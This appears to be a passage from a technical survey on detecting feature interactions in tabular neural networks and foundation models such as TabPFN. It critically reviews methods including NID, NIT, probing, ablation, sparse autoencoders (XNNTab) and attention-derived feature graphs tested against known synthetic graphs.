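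Other researchers have tried to replace NID's cutoff with a limit on false discoveries. *DeepROCK* (2023) gives each feature a knockoff, which is a synthetic copy that imitates the feature's correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about the outcome. The scores of pairs that contain knockoffs show how high a false pair can score by chance. Diamond, the method in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024), uses the same idea. It worked with both a score based on MLP weights and derivative-based scores.

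But knockoffs do not prevent false detections when a network has modelled main effects as interactions. When Gao and Sun ran Diamond on additive data with 50 features, it reported at least one false interaction in 65 percent of runs with an MLP and 90 percent with boosted trees. Nearly all the false pairs from the trees joined two features with main effects. Since knockoffs have no main effects, pairs that contain them score too low for a fair comparison.

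### Training a network to keep interactions apart

Another approach is to change the network so that its connections show which features interact. In *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*, Tsang, Liu and colleagues first examined whether interactions stay separate above the first layer. They trained networks with four hidden layers on x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, set small weights to zero, and counted the units connected to both products. With an L1 or L2 penalty, the first layer kept the products mostly separate, but nearly every second-layer unit that represented either product mixed the two, whatever the threshold for a small weight. This supports NID's focus on the first layer, but it also means the later layers do not show which interactions are separate.

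NIT divides the network above the first layer into blocks, 20 in the experiments, and adds up their outputs. For each block and feature, a trained gate close to 0 or 1 determines whether the feature enters the block. The number of features that enter is the block's order. During training, the following penalty is added to the prediction error:

max(largest order − K, 0) + λ × average order of the blocks in use

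K is the highest order the analyst wants to allow, and λ controls how strongly training favours smaller blocks. For ab + c with K = 2, the penalty would be 1.5λ with one block for a and b and another for c, or 1 + 3λ with a single block for all three features. Once the largest order has settled at K or below, the gates stay fixed and training continues without the penalty.

Features can interact in the finished network only if they share a block, whatever the network's weights. Those that share a block may still have additive effects, so the blocks give only an upper limit on the interactions. The table compares NIT with an ordinary MLP on three real datasets.

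| Dataset and measure | NIT, pairs only | NIT, higher limit | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, error | 0.448 | 0.43 (K = 4) | 0.445 |
| Bike rentals, error | 0.31 | 0.240 (K = 4) | 0.22 |
| Readmission to intensive care, AUC of predictions | 0.76 | 0.77 (K = 6) | 0.771 |

Pairwise interactions were enough for housing and nearly enough for readmission, but limiting NIT to pairs raised the error on bike rentals by about 40 percent. There is less evidence that NIT finds the right interactions. It was tested on only one function with known interactions, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, where it separated the two products completely. Tsang and colleagues warn that training may settle on the wrong interactions, and they leave competitive interaction detection to future work. NIT also cannot explain a network that a lender already uses, because it trains a new one.

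### Embeddings, attention and foundation models

When a feature is embedded, it has several weights at each first-layer unit, and the analyst must combine them before taking the minimum across features. The interaction strengths that NID computes then depend on the embedding's scale, which is arbitrary.

Havrylenko and Heger (2022), in *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks*, adapted NID to embeddings for car insurance. They train a network to correct an insurer's existing regression model, then use NID to find interactions the regression lacks. According to Gao and Sun, this procedure recommended an interaction on French data between region and bonus-malus level, which reflects a driver's past claims. Gao and Sun checked such interactions by training two boosted-tree models on separate policies. The region and bonus-malus interaction was among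 the stronger ones in the first model, but the second model reproduced it well enough to pass Gao and Sun's test in only one of five splits of the data. The interaction may be partly noise, although trees and neural networks can also learn different interactions.

Attention is a bigger obstacle because a feature-wise transformer computes new weights for mixing features for every row, so there is no fixed matrix of first-layer weights to read. Tsang, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Interaction Interpretability*, avoided the problem by applying NID to a second network, an MLP. They took a row, switched off random sets of its features, recorded the original model's outputs, and trained the MLP on 5,000 such examples. They repeated this for 1,000 rows and counted the interactions found to rank them across the whole dataset.

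They applied this procedure to AutoInt, an attention-based model that predicts clicks on advertisements. Adding the detected combinations as new features improved the predictions of other models. This shows that the combinations were useful, but not that AutoInt used them. The procedure also loses NID's main advantage because it needs thousands of outputs for every row. For pairs of features in a single row, Tsang and colleagues preferred to compute derivatives of the second network because these are exact.

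No one appears to have tested NID or NIT with known interactions on RealMLP, FT-Transformer or TabPFN. The closest recent work, *TFM-Retouche* (2026), trains a small adapter with explicit products alongside a foundation model and reads interactions from the adapter's weights, which don't describe the foundation model itself.

An analyst who uses a foundation model without retraining it cannot detect a table's interactions from the weights alone. Suppose the analyst gives TabPFN one table generated by ab + c and another generated by a + bc. The weights are the same in both cases, but a and b interact only in the first function, and b and c only in the second. Any difference in the detected interactions must come from the labelled rows and the hidden values the network computes from them.

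## What have studies of hidden representations found?

Everything a foundation model infers about a new table passes through its hidden values, or activations. Researchers study these in three main ways. They use probes to test whether some quantity can be calculated from the activations. In patching and ablation, they change some activations to see whether the output depends on them. They also use sparse autoencoders to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few patterns chosen from a long list, hoping that each pattern means something.

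### What probes, patching and ablation can prove

Suppose a network for y = ab + c has three hidden values, h₁ = ab + c, h₂ = ab and h₃ = c, and outputs h₁.

A linear probe is a regression that predicts a quantity of interest from a weighted sum of the activations. The analyst fits the probe to ab on many rows and checks the fit on new ones. Here the fit is perfect, because ab equals h₂ and also equals h₁ − h₃. This proves that the activations contain the product, but not that the network uses h₂. In fact, the output does not depend on h₂.

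Ablation removes an activation, for example by setting it to 0, and measures how much the output changes. Removing h₂ changes nothing, while removing h₁ destroys the prediction. Patching compares two runs. Let the clean run have a = 2, b = 3 and c = 1, for an output of 7, and let the corrupted run have b = 0, for an output of 1. The analyst copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and computes

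restoration = (patched output − corrupted output) / (clean output − corrupted output)

Copying h₁ restores 100 percent of the gap and copying h₂ restores none of it.

A small ablation effect is harder to interpret than a large one, because other parts of the network may compensate. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, skipped single layers in six tabular foundation models and measured prediction quality at each later layer. After they skipped a middle or late layer, predictions often got worse at first and then recovered, most clearly in TabPFN v2. Skipping the first layer usually did lasting damage. They also trained a small model that applies one layer six times, and it predicted almost as well as a model with six different layers. If layers do overlapping work, a feature interaction may not be confined to a single layer.

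### The product inside TabPFN v2

In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave TabPFN v2, a 12-layer model, a table generated by the formula ab + c. They trained linear probes to recover the product ab from the model's activations for new rows. The product was highly decodable in the middle layers, with a sharp rise at layer 6, and became less decodable towards the last layer. They interpret this as evidence that TabPFN computes the formula in order, multiplying before it adds.

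A good fit does prove something. A weighted sum of activations that contain no interaction between a and b cannot equal ab, so some activation must combine the two. (The fit has to be very good, though, because an additive function can come close to ab if a and b are nearly always positive.)

The order of the steps is much less certain. In the same study, probes could decode the final answer by layer 5, and could also decode a, b and c from the part of the network that holds the answer. Whenever both ab + c and c can be decoded, ab can be too, by subtracting one probe from the other. So ab would be decodable even if TabPFN never computed it as a separate step.

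Networks can also contain combinations of features with no apparent use. The LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* discusses evidence of this for XOR in language models, and one commenter suggests that such combinations arise naturally when a model computes many things in the same units. A probe tests only a combination that the analyst has already thought of, so mapping interactions this way would require training a probe for every pair of features and every plausible form of interaction.

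Gupta and colleagues also tried to decode the coefficients of linear functions, αx + βy. They gave TabPFN many separate tables with different coefficients, pooled the activations, and trained one probe on all of them. The probe fitted even its training data poorly. When they combined the tables into one, with an extra column indicating which coefficients applied, the probes worked well. Gupta and colleagues suspect that these probes identified which group a row came from rather than decoding the coefficients. They conclude that TabPFN has no fixed code for coefficients across tables. If the same is true of products, an analyst would need new probes for every table.

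The rest of a network may be unable to use information that a probe can decode. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) disabled the last block of TabICLv2's column-embedding network, which compresses each row into a vector. The model's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points. A probe trained on the intact model dropped from 0.812 to 0.555, but a new probe trained on the damaged activations still reached 0.752. Most of the information had survived, but in a form that the later layers could not use.

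Biloš and colleagues' study of TabPFN v2 suggests how a model could handle an interaction without representing it. At layer 9, attention between rows concentrates on a few labelled rows, and an attention-weighted vote among them closely tracks the model's predicted probabilities (an average correlation of 0.89 over 49 datasets). Spreading this attention evenly over all the rows cut accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common class. A similar rule describes the regression version. It could predict ab + c at (a, b, c) = (2, 3, 1) by averaging the outcomes of labelled rows with similar values, which are all near 7, without any activation having to equal ab. Biloš and colleagues present the vote as a description of how the model behaves, and leave open whether the model literally computes it. The rule does not carry over to TabICLv2, where it loses about 40 percentage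 points of accuracy.

### Removing attention heads from TabPFN-2.5

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, June 2026) used interventions instead of probes to study the regression version of TabPFN-2.5. The team overlapped with that of the earlier probing study, but the first author is a different Gupta. In each of the model's 18 layers, three attention heads (separate attention calculations done in parallel) mix information between the features of a row. The team removed these heads one at a time on two tasks. The first had the target ab + c, and the second had 50 features and the target (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₅₀)², in which every pair of features interacts. All features were independent and standard normal.

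The table gives the largest effect of removing each head, in standard deviations, and the layer where it occurred.

| Head | ab + c | 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 (layer 13) | 0.023 (layer 15) |
| 1 | 0.016 (layer 12) | 0.035 (layer 17) |
| 2 | 0.076 (layer 0) | 0.074 (layer 16) |

On ab + c, head 2 mattered about five times as much as any other head. On the larger task, head 2's effect peaked at layer 16 instead of layer 0, which the team tentatively attributes to the task's complexity. But its effect at layer 0 was still 0.066, so the early peak hardly shrank and a slightly higher one appeared later. Head 2 of layer 0 and head 2 of layer 16 are also different components with separate weights, even though they share a number.

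All these effects are small. If the unit is the standard deviation of the output, deleting ab from ab + c would change a prediction by 0.45 on average, six times the effect of the most important head. Either several heads contribute to computing ab, or other heads compensate when one is missing.

On ab + c, heads 0 and 2 in layer 0 were equally selective, with an attention entropy of 0.22 on a scale from 0 (all the weight in one place) to 1 (weight spread evenly). Removing head 2 had the largest effect in the experiment, but removing head 0 had almost none. Concentrated attention therefore does not show that a head matters to the prediction.

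Patching whole layers restored about 100 percent of the output at every depth, which Gupta and colleagues consider consistent with a highly distributed representation. But the later layers compute the output only from the patched layer's activations, so replacing all of them with clean ones guarantees full restoration regardless of how the network represents the task.

The same team ablated the blocks into which TabPFN-2.5 divides a row. On ab + c, they label the blocks a, b, c and the answer, and report that removing the first three changed the prediction by up to 37, 39 and 1 percent respectively. These results may not be evidence that a and b work together and c acts separately, because the labels don't match the paper's own account of the software. The software turns the three columns into seven (the originals, a transformed copy of each, and a "fingerprint" column at the end) and then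 groups them in threes. A block can therefore contain several features, and the third block, labelled c, may contain only the fingerprint, which would explain its tiny effect equally well.

Finally, the team tried to steer the model. They averaged the activations for rows of ab + c, subtracted the average for the same rows with b set to 0, and added the difference to the activations of new rows. This had no useful effect at any strength. They attribute this to the way TabPFN works out each task afresh from the labelled rows, which would fit the failure of the pooled coefficient probes. A simpler possible explanation is that b is positive as often as negative, so anything in the activations proportional to b or ab averages out to zero. The averaged difference was in fact about 300 times smaller than the differences for single rows. Repeating the test with only positive features would help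 distinguish the two explanations.

Other interventions have focused on which features matter. *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes weakening the messages from features inside TabPFN v2. When half of the 10 or 20 features affected the outcome, weakening the messages from those features typically changed the model more than weakening messages from the others. This distinguishes relevant from irrelevant features, but an additive function, which has no interactions, would show the same difference.

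### Neurons that respond to one concept

An interaction would be easier to find if single neurons had clear meanings. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for such neurons in TabPFN, using four prediction tasks from a hospital emergency department. The title refers to a hypothetical cell in neuroscience that responds only to one's grandmother. The study used diagnostic codes as concepts and treated the 2,304 numbers that represent the target column across 12 layers as neurons.

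One study measured how strongly each neuron was associated with each diagnosis, then computed the neuron's selectivity, the share of its total association that came from a single diagnosis. The highest selectivity was 0.73, so no neuron was a grandmother cell, meaning one associated with only one diagnosis. On two of the four tasks, the best match between a neuron and a diagnosis was statistically significant. One of these matches was between a neuron in layer 8 and transport accidents, in a model that predicted hospital admission.

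A follow-up study, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), examined a 24-layer version of TabPFN using stricter tests, which shuffle the diagnoses to estimate how high a score can get by chance. Fewer than 1 percent of neurons were significantly associated with a diagnosis and selective for it. One neuron in layer 22 responded to diseases of the circulatory system. Among patients with such diseases, irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure were two of the four features most closely associated with the neuron, and Knauer and colleagues suggest that it integrates related features. However, these associations are consistent with either adding or multiplying the features, and features that are only added do not interact.

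### XNNTab, from hidden units to named directions

If single neurons rarely have clear meanings, perhaps combinations of them do. A sparse autoencoder searches for such combinations. It takes a list of activations h and computes a new list s, then tries to rebuild h from s:

s = ReLU(Mh + k)

ĥ = Mᵀs

Here M is a table of weights, Mᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, k is a list of constants and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each row of M is a pattern of activations, which researchers call a direction, and each number in s measures how strongly the corresponding direction is present. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of s, so most of the numbers in s should be at or near 0 for any one row of data.

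Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, built this step into a tabular classifier called XNNTab. For the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, it works as follows:

1. Train an MLP with hidden layers of 100, 64 and 32 units.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder with 64 directions on the 32 values of the last hidden layer.
3. Freeze the hidden layers and the autoencoder, and retrain the output weights W on the reconstruction ĥ.
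4. Multiply W by Mᵀ. Since Wĥ = WMᵀs, each direction now has a single weight for each class, and the score for a class is a weighted sum of directions.
5. Name each direction. Find the training rows in which it is strongest, and search for a short rule that is true only of rows in that group. If there are several, keep the one that covers the most rows.

The rule for one direction on the Adult dataset was "age at most 20.5 and at most 24.5 working hours a week". The rules had about two conditions on average.

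The table compares XNNTab with four other models by macro F1, which averages a score for correct classification over the classes.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | MLP | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| Bank churn | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| Credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
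| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 |
| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 |
| Cars | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

XNNTab scored within 0.01 of the ordinary MLP on every dataset, so the autoencoder barely affected performance. It outperformed the decision tree on every dataset and logistic regression on all but the credit data, where they tied. Boosted trees clearly outperformed XNNTab on the forest cover data.

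Each rule is short, but the full explanation of a prediction can be long because many directions may be active at once. On average, a prediction involved about 29 strongly active directions on Adult and 115 of 175 on forest cover, though only 3 on the spam data. Many of the rules also overlap, and in an earlier paper, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), the same researchers acknowledge that several are redundant. For example, three directions on Adult all describe people with capital gains above about $15,000, with small extra conditions such as being at most 72 years old. Some directions have no rule but still contribute to the prediction.

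### Does a named direction state how its features combine?

A rule with two conditions does not necessarily indicate an interaction, because the rule describes the rows where a direction is strongest, and an additive direction can produce the same rule as a product. Let x₁ be 1 if an applicant rents and x₂ be 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, with both 0 otherwise. The directions x₁ + x₂ and x₁x₂ are both strongest for applicants who rent and have missed a payment, so both could be named "rents and has missed a payment", but only the product contains an interaction. The directions differ in rows where only one condition holds, where the sum is 1 and the product is 0. The rule is false in those rows for both directions, so it does not show this difference, but the network's output depends on the direction's actual value in every row.

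The rules also leave out many of the rows they are meant to describe. The rule about young people with short working hours covers 43 percent of the rows that strongly activate its direction (754 of 1,758). A different combination of features could activate the direction in the rest.

Because XNNTab's output is linear, an analyst could calculate the exact four-point contrast of the class score for, say, age and working hours by multiplying each direction's contrast by its output weight and adding up the results. This would show which directions create the interaction and which cancel it. The calculation would have to include the unnamed directions, and it would not use the names. Elhadri and colleagues tested XNNTab only on real datasets, where the true interactions are unknown, so their results do not show whether its rules identify interacting features.

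There is a further limit in how a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, point out that it can only add directions together. In a language model, a direction for "star" and one for "coffee" can add up to a text that mentions both, but the sum cannot distinguish this from the company Starbucks. The autoencoder has to use a separate direction for Starbucks, which then gives no indication of its parts. Their alternative also multiplies directions in pairs and trios:

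ĥ = constant + Σ sᵢdᵢ + Σ sᵢsⱼdᵢⱼ + Σ sᵢsⱼsₗdᵢⱼₗ

Each d is a pattern that the sum adds to the reconstruction. The pairs and trios share a small set of patterns to keep the number of parameters manageable. On four language models, the new directions were about 8 percent better on average at identifying known concepts, with similar reconstruction errors. The learned pair weights barely correlated (0.06) with how often two directions occurred together, so they did not just reflect co-occurrence.

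Koromilas and colleagues did not test tabular models. In a tabular model, each pair would consist of two directions. If one direction mixes income with loan amount and the other mixes age with housing, their product does not identify a pair of columns.

Gene-expression data is closer to an ordinary table, since each biological cell can be a row and each gene a column. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to two foundation models for such data, with 32 directions active at a time out of thousands. The directions reflected known biology but contained little information about which genes regulate which others. Directions can apparently be meaningful and still contain very little information about how the original columns affect one another.

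### How reliable are sparse autoencoders?

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the directions that produced them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on synthetic activations whose directions they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct total number of directions and the correct number used in each activation.

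When all the directions were equally common, three of the four methods explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the true directions, and one of them found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of directions active for every input, found 99.9 percent. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, TopK found 43 percent and the others found 7 to 9 percent, mainly the most common ones.

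They then compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones on a language model, where the true directions are unknown. In one baseline, every direction had to stay close to its random starting value. This baseline scored 0.87 for how well short descriptions matched its directions, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. For editing facts in the model's output, the baseline scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoder scored 0.72.

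This baseline was not completely random, because its directions could still move a moderate distance during training. When the directions could not move at all, editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62 and reconstruction was much worse, so training does help. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

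XNNTab's autoencoders are far smaller than these. They have one to three directions per hidden unit, compared with 32 in the tests above, which should make the true directions easier to find. But its accuracy is no evidence that it finds them. With two directions per hidden unit, an autoencoder could copy each unit and its negative, because

ReLU(h) − ReLU(−h) = h

The reconstruction would be perfect and XNNTab would predict exactly as well as the MLP, but the directions would be no easier to interpret than the original units. The sparsity penalty discourages some such solutions, though showing how well it works would require a test on known directions or a comparison with random ones.

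The directions can also vary between training runs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how many directions were shared by autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. The overlap ranged from about 6 to 74 percent, depending on the model, layer and settings. If XNNTab's directions vary this much, two analysts could explain the same MLP with different lists of rules and get nearly identical predictions from both.

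## Do attention maps and learned feature graphs show how predictors relate?

Feature-wise transformers compute a weight for every pair of features, and some later networks treat the features as points in a graph and learn a weight for each connection. Both produce a matrix that looks like an interaction map. For the lender's four features, how the network uses these weights and its training objective determine whether a large weight between income and loan amount means that the network combines the two.

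### How features exchange information in a graph

In a feature graph, each feature is a node, and each edge between two nodes has a weight. Other graph networks for tables connect similar rows instead, and Li, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Tabular Data Learning*, survey both kinds. Each node has a vector, which starts as the embedding of the feature's value in the current row. In every layer, the nodes update their vectors by message passing, which Dubbeldam and colleagues write in general form as

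hᵢ(new) = φ(hᵢ, ⊕ⱼ ψ(hᵢ, hⱼ, Aᵢⱼ))

The function ψ computes a message from feature j to feature i, using their vectors and the edge weight Aᵢⱼ. The operator ⊕ combines the messages, usually by adding them, and φ computes feature i's new vector from its old one and the combined messages.

In the simplest version, each message is the sender's value times the edge weight, and the receiver adds the messages to its own value. Suppose a = 2, b = 3 and c = 1, and the edges from b and c to a have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The new value at the node for a is 2 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.6. In the next layer, that node passes on a value that already includes b and c.

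This new value is a + 0.8b + 0.2c, which contains no interaction. An interaction can arise if the weight changes with the features' values, as it does in attention, or if φ is nonlinear. A map of average weights doesn't show whether either is true. Two features can also interact without an edge between them. If a third node applies ReLU to the sum of messages from a and b, the two features interact at that node even if the edge between them has zero weight.

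In many of these networks, the third node represents the target. FT-Transformer, T2G-Former and INCE each have an extra node for the target and compute the prediction from that node's final vector. FiGNN has no target node and combines the vectors of all the features at the end.

### How four networks obtain their matrices

FT-Transformer computes a score for each pair of vectors, and softmax turns each row of the score matrix into positive weights that sum to 1. Each combination of applicant, layer and attention head has its own matrix, so an analyst who wants a single map has to average them.

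Li, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Fi-GNN*, designed FiGNN to predict clicks on advertisements. According to *From Features to Graphs* (2025), it was the first network to model interactions for this task on a feature graph, and most of its successors also let attention or edge weights determine the graph. Its weights are

wᵢⱼ = exp(LeakyReLU(u·eᵢ + v·eⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(LeakyReLU(u·eᵢ + v·eₖ))

where each e is a feature's vector, u and v are trained lists of numbers, and LeakyReLU shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with 0.

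This formula limits the graphs that FiGNN can represent. In the row for feature i, the term u·eᵢ is the same for every possible partner, and neither LeakyReLU nor the exponential changes the order of the scores. The ranking therefore depends only on v·eⱼ, so the other features appear in the same order in every row. Suppose the loan amount interacts only with income, and purpose only with housing. The graph should rank income above housing in the row for loan amount and housing above income in the row for purpose, but FiGNN cannot produce both rankings for the same applicant.

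T2G-Former, which Yan, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *T2G-Former*, combines two scores. One depends on the features' values in the current row:

score = Σₖ rₖ fᵢₖ gⱼₖ

Here fᵢ and gⱼ are transformed versions of the two features' vectors, and r is a trained list of numbers. If every rₖ equals 1, the formula gives an ordinary attention score. The other score compares trained embeddings of the columns, which are the same for every applicant. The network keeps an edge only if this score exceeds a threshold, so the graph of which features may exchange messages is fixed. The first score sets the weights on the edges that remain. Yan and colleagues also exclude edges from a feature to itself.

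INCE, by Villaizán-Vallelado and colleagues, has a vector for each edge rather than a single number. A separate calculation converts these vectors into numbers between 0 and 1, with lower numbers for stronger relations. Dubbeldam and colleagues subtract these numbers from 1 to make them comparable with the other networks' weights.

### The case for reading the weights as a map

The argument for reading attention maps and learned graphs as relationships between predictors is that passing messages between unrelated features should not improve predictions, so training should reduce the weights between them. An attention matrix also has the right shape for an interaction map because a table always has the same columns, whereas in a language model the matrix changes size with sentence length.

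Yan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a medical table. Height and weight together indicate physique, and weight and blood pressure together indicate cardiovascular health. They consider the pair of height and blood pressure meaningless, and HIV antibodies unrelated to the other three measurements. A good graph would have edges only for the first two pairs. Li, Cui and colleagues also write that FiGNN's edge weights reflect the importance of different interactions and can provide "good explanations".

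Most of the evidence that attention maps and learned graphs show how predictors relate consists of pictures. Dubbeldam and colleagues reviewed nine attention-based and graph-based networks and found that the matrices of eight had been assessed by eye. For five of the eight, the paper showed a heat map or graph of real data and argued that the connected features were plausibly related. The SAINT paper used images of handwritten digits, and the TabNet and Table2Graph papers used synthetic tables.

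Plausibility is a weak test because people can find a reason for almost any edge. For example, a heat map that connected height and blood pressure would also look sensible, because both increase as children grow. The synthetic tables were not a much better test. Their features were independent and each affected only the target, so there was no graph among the features to recover.

FT-Transformer was the exception. The paper introducing it used average attention to measure the importance of single features, and the resulting ranking was similar to that from integrated gradients, a standard importance score based on derivatives. This result is not evidence about how pairs of features relate.

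### A test against known graphs

Dubbeldam and colleagues tested FT-Transformer, FiGNN, T2G-Former and INCE on six synthetic datasets with known graphs. Each dataset had ten variables, and they picked one at random as the target.

Three datasets were multivariate normal. For each, the researchers drew a random graph in which each of the 45 pairs of variables had a 26.7 percent chance of an edge, which gives about 12 edges. They then drew a covariance matrix that fitted the graph and sampled rows from the normal distribution with that covariance.

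The other three came from structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its parents plus noise. Three hidden root variables fed ten observed ones, arranged in three layers. The functions were smooth and nonlinear, such as (x₁x₂ + x₃²)/3 for a variable with three parents. The researchers turned the causal arrows into a dependence graph by dropping the arrows' directions and joining any two variables that had a child in common. They also removed the hidden roots and joined the variables each root had fed.

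They trained each network to predict the target from 1,000 to 4,000 rows, tuned its settings in 50 trials, and repeated the final training ten times for each split of the data. For the attention-based weights, they averaged over test rows, heads and layers, ignored each feature's weight on itself, and divided each row of the matrix by its largest remaining weight. They then computed the AUC of these weights for recovering the true edges.

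For comparison, they ran BDgraph, a statistical program that one of them had co-developed. It estimates the graph directly, by estimating how likely each possible edge is given the data. In normally distributed data, two variables are independent given all the others exactly when their entry in the inverse covariance matrix is zero. In a chain x₀ – x₁ – x₂ with correlations of 0.5 between neighbours, x₀ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.25, but their entry in the inverse matrix is zero, so the correct graph has no edge between them.

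The table gives the average AUC with 4,000 training rows.

| Dataset | FT-Transformer | FiGNN | INCE | T2G-Former | BDgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal 1 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Normal 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Normal 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Causal 1 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Causal 2 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Causal 3 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

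Averaged over the datasets, all four networks scored close to 0.5, the same as random guessing. Dubbeldam and colleagues got similar results with more data, up to 100,000 rows, although they tested this on only two of the datasets and without tuning. They conclude that these graphs should not be used to explain a model.

The averages hide differences between datasets. FT-Transformer scored higher than BDgraph on the first causal dataset but well below chance on the second. If its weights were random, scores from repeated training runs would scatter around 0.5, but the runs on each dataset gave similar scores, with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.09. The weights must follow a stable pattern that happened to match the graph on the first dataset and contradict it on the second.

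FiGNN's low scores may partly come from how the researchers completed its matrix. FiGNN has no target node, so they filled in zeros for every pair that includes the target, which ranks all the target's true edges at the bottom. If five of the 12 true edges involve the target, random weights for the remaining pairs would give an average AUC of 0.35.

Dividing by the largest weight can also make an isolated feature appear to have a strong edge. Such a feature should put most of its weight on itself, for example 0.94, with 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 on the others. Dividing the last three weights by the largest of them gives 1, 0.67 and 0.33. The weights of T2G-Former and FiGNN have a similar defect even without this division, because neither network allows a feature to put weight on itself.

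### Why accurate predictions do not require a correct graph

Training penalizes the four networks only for errors in the predicted target. Two sets of edge weights that give the same predictions therefore have the same loss, even if only one matches the true graph. For example, a message of size 2 with a weight of 0.1 has the same effect as a message of size 0.2 with a weight of 1. A large weight can also have little effect, since removing the highly selective attention head in TabPFN-2.5 barely changed the output.

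Dubbeldam and colleagues argue that good prediction should still favour the true graph. In the chain x₀ – x₁ – x₂, a network that predicts x₂ should rely on x₁, because x₀ is a noisier substitute that adds nothing once x₁ is known. But this argument applies only to edges that involve the target, and with ten variables, 36 of the 45 pairs do not include it. Once a network has the values of the target's neighbours, neither the remaining features nor the edges among them can improve its prediction.

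Suppose three of 12 true edges involve the target. A network that ranked all the target's pairs correctly and the other pairs randomly would have an average AUC of about 0.69. So a score near 0.5 suggests that the averaged weights missed some of the target's edges too, but a network could predict the target perfectly without scoring 1.

### Restricting a network to the true edges

Dubbeldam and colleagues also trained the networks with every false edge blocked. This improved most predictions when data were scarce. The effect was largest on the first causal dataset, where the networks explained the following shares of the target's variance (R²):

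| Network | All edges, 1,000 rows | True edges, 1,000 rows | All edges, 4,000 rows | True edges, 4,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.685 | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| INCE | 0.617 | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.720 |
| T2G-Former | 0.606 | 0.695 | 0.708 | 0.722 |
| FiGNN | 0.686 | 0.677 | 0.712 | 0.713 |

TabPFN reached 0.720 from 1,000 rows without being given any graph, while BDgraph, whose predictions are linear, reached only 0.29. Knowing the graph is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient to predict well.

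FiGNN was the exception. With 1,000 rows, the true graph improved its predictions on two datasets and made them slightly worse on the other four. Dubbeldam and colleagues attribute this to FiGNN's lack of a target node. T2G-Former also benefited less from the true graph when they removed its target node.

The improvement may come mostly from selecting the right features, rather than from correct edges between them. In a network with a target node, blocking the false edges shows which features are the target's neighbours, and so which ones to use. It doesn't show this in FiGNN, which combines all nine features at the end whatever the graph.

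A later experiment supports this. Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, changed the attention of a trained TabPFN v2 without retraining it. They added a constant to the attention scores between the target and the features that a causal graph marked as relevant. When the test data came from a different distribution than the training data, this raised the AUC by 0.011 on average, while a random graph gave no improvement. Adding a fixed constant to the scores between features linked in the graph did not help. The improvement from the target's links disappeared in TabPFN-2.5, and there was no material gain on the hospital data that motivated the work.

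### Does averaging hide a correct graph?

Averaging attention weights over layers and heads could hide a head that matches the true graph. Dubbeldam and colleagues acknowledge this but say they found no strong evidence that combining the weights differently would change their conclusions. They left out tabular foundation models because TabPFN's attention runs between groups of features rather than single columns.

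Li, Al Jorf and colleagues have since examined TabPFN v2's attention layer by layer. They generated 300 linear causal models and 300 nonlinear ones, each with 5 to 12 variables, and used the last variable in the causal order as the target. They measured how well the target's attention to each feature distinguished the target's direct causes from the other features. The table gives the AUC for the linear models, averaged over heads.

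| Layer | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

From layer 5 onwards, attention identified most of the direct causes. The choice of layers matters for the target's edges, because an average over all layers would have mixed these results with those from the early layers, where attention was uninformative or even misleading. A similar pattern may exist in the four smaller networks, but TabPFN's pretraining on tables from causal models could also explain why its results differ from theirs.

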